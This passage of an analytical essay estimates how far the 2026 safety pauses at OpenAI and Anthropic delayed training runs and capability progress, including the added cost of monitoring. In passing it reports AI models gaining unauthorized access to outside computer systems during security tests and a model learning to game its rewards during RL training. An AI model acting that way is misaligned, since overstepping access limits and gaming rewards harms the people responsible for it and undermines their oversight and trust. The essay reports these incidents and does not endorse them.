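In late September OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the first Astra model, because the new model had done worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. The decision came at about the same time as the autumn pause, but it cancelled the release of a model OpenAI could already test and didn't pause training.

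Canceling a release does not by itself postpone the next training run, and it might even free staff and chips set aside for the launch. Customers had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November 17, less than two months after the decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A count of "pauses" that included GPT-6.1 Astra would combine release delays with training delays.

### Anthropic's narrower pause

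Anthropic stopped part of its RL training after its models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a tool to monitor them. By August 31 most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a newer version of the tool.

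This was the narrowest of the pauses. An RL run uses a large mixture of environments, so Anthropic could have continued a run without the risky ones and returned to them later. The resulting model might have been weaker in the skills those environments train, but the run would not necessarily have ended later. Anthropic did not name any model that the pause had delayed.

In April Anthropic had done almost the reverse and stopped preparation. For about a month it froze all changes to its RL training environments, because staff were producing new ones faster than they could check them. Teams used the time to test what they had built. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairs.

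The freeze delayed new environments by up to a month, but it probably set progress back by less than that. Faulty environments can spoil a training run. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Developers lose days like this even without a pause, so it is hard to attribute a delay of a few days to a pause.

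Anthropic began moving researchers and engineers to security work in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. The transfer was mostly over before the July incidents became public, so the summer pause did not cause the interruption to those teams' research.

### The six-week delay to pretraining

The pause that began in November is the only one that affected a pretraining run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, which puts the delay at "at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and do more work on its alignment before training began; no incident prompted the pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay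 if it isn't satisfied by January.

It is also the only case in which a developer has given both the month a run would have started and the earliest month it can now start. That makes it the clearest launch delay of the year, although only Anthropic can confirm the original date.

The finished model could be delayed by less than six weeks. Suppose the run would have taken four months and Anthropic's compute grows fourfold a year. Six weeks of growth gives it 17 percent more compute, and the catch-up formula from earlier then puts the model about 24 days late instead of 42. If better methods add a threefold gain a year, the model is about 12 days late. Both estimates are generous because they assume Anthropic puts the new compute and methods to use at once.

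Two other changes, by contrast, slow the research that would otherwise make up for the late start. Anthropic has already reassigned "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. At least some of the first group had been working on making models more capable, according to UA.News. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, so some staff had to keep working with older tools.

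Investors did not seem to mind the pause, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a longer pause, because the share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which buyers at the November offering could have taken into account.

### The cost of monitoring after a pause

OpenAI has used more compute for monitoring since its summer pause. It now monitors all RL training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors.

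Inference means running a model to produce output, such as its attempts at tasks during RL training. The 20 percent doesn't apply to the compute that updates the model's parameters. If attempts account for 70 percent of a run's compute, monitoring adds 14 percent to the total. On a fixed number of chips, a 100-day run would then take 114 days, a delay as long as the two-week pause.

The next run would also be 14 percent more expensive, but the delay would not necessarily keep growing. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year adds 14 percent in about five weeks, so it would stay about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, at least in chips.

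The true effect is probably smaller than in this example. OpenAI was already monitoring its frontier RL runs before July, so part of the 20 percent isn't new, and the company notes that the overhead varies a lot between types of work. But a pause that ends only when a developer has new safeguards can cause lasting delays comparable to the pause itself. A plain six-month ban would not, because developers could resume exactly as before.

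### Why capability trends can't settle it

If the pauses caused large delays, measurements of AI progress should show a dip in the second half of 2026. Delays of a few weeks are too small to produce a visible dip. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so two weeks of progress are worth about 0.6 points. Revisions to the index can be nearly that large. For example, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition of its table and at 142.7 in a later one.

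The frontier also moves in steps, because the index can rise only when somebody releases a model. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so a rise of 15 points a year works out to roughly two points per step. Even the six weeks that Anthropic added to its schedule correspond to only 1.7 points, less than one typical step.

The scores of OpenAI's models are no more helpful. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released about thirteen months later, a score of 167, a gain of 15.7 points a year. If Astra had come out two weeks earlier with the same score, the rate would have been 16.3. That difference of 0.6 points a year is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's two estimates of the recent trend, 14 and 15 points a year.

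The effect of the pauses is harder to isolate at Anthropic because the company's pace of development was changing at the same time. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. That year included the April freeze and the summer pause. Anthropic might have improved its models even faster without the pauses, so the doubling doesn't prove that they caused no delay.

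### What self-imposed pauses leave untested

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses were much shorter than the six months proposed in 2023. Eleven days, or even ten weeks, is less time than a developer waits for a large order of chips. None of the companies had to decide whether to cancel construction, and few researchers would leave a company over a stop of that length. The cases therefore don't show whether a long pause would do lasting damage to the supply of chips or staff.

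The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic could continue most of its RL training, and OpenAI could prioritize safety research when it moved jobs to more secure systems. Under a legal ban, a developer would have to wait for a fixed date or a regulator's approval even after finishing its own security work. Developers could easily lose more training time in a week under a legal ban on all large runs than in a week of these pauses. They might lose less research time, since OpenAI's restrictions also shut down tools that researchers use for small experiments, and a ban on large runs would not affect those tools.

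Nobody could have started a run early to avoid OpenAI's pauses, because the pauses followed incidents that the company had not expected. Anthropic knew about its pretraining delay in advance, but a company has no reason to start a run early to avoid a restriction it has just set for itself.

There is also almost no evidence about how rivals respond to a pause, because they often couldn't tell who had stopped. On August 19, the day after OpenAI announced its summer pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Anthropic had probably already paused its own higher-risk RL training by then, but it didn't disclose this for another twelve days. An observer that week would have concluded that Anthropic kept training after OpenAI stopped.
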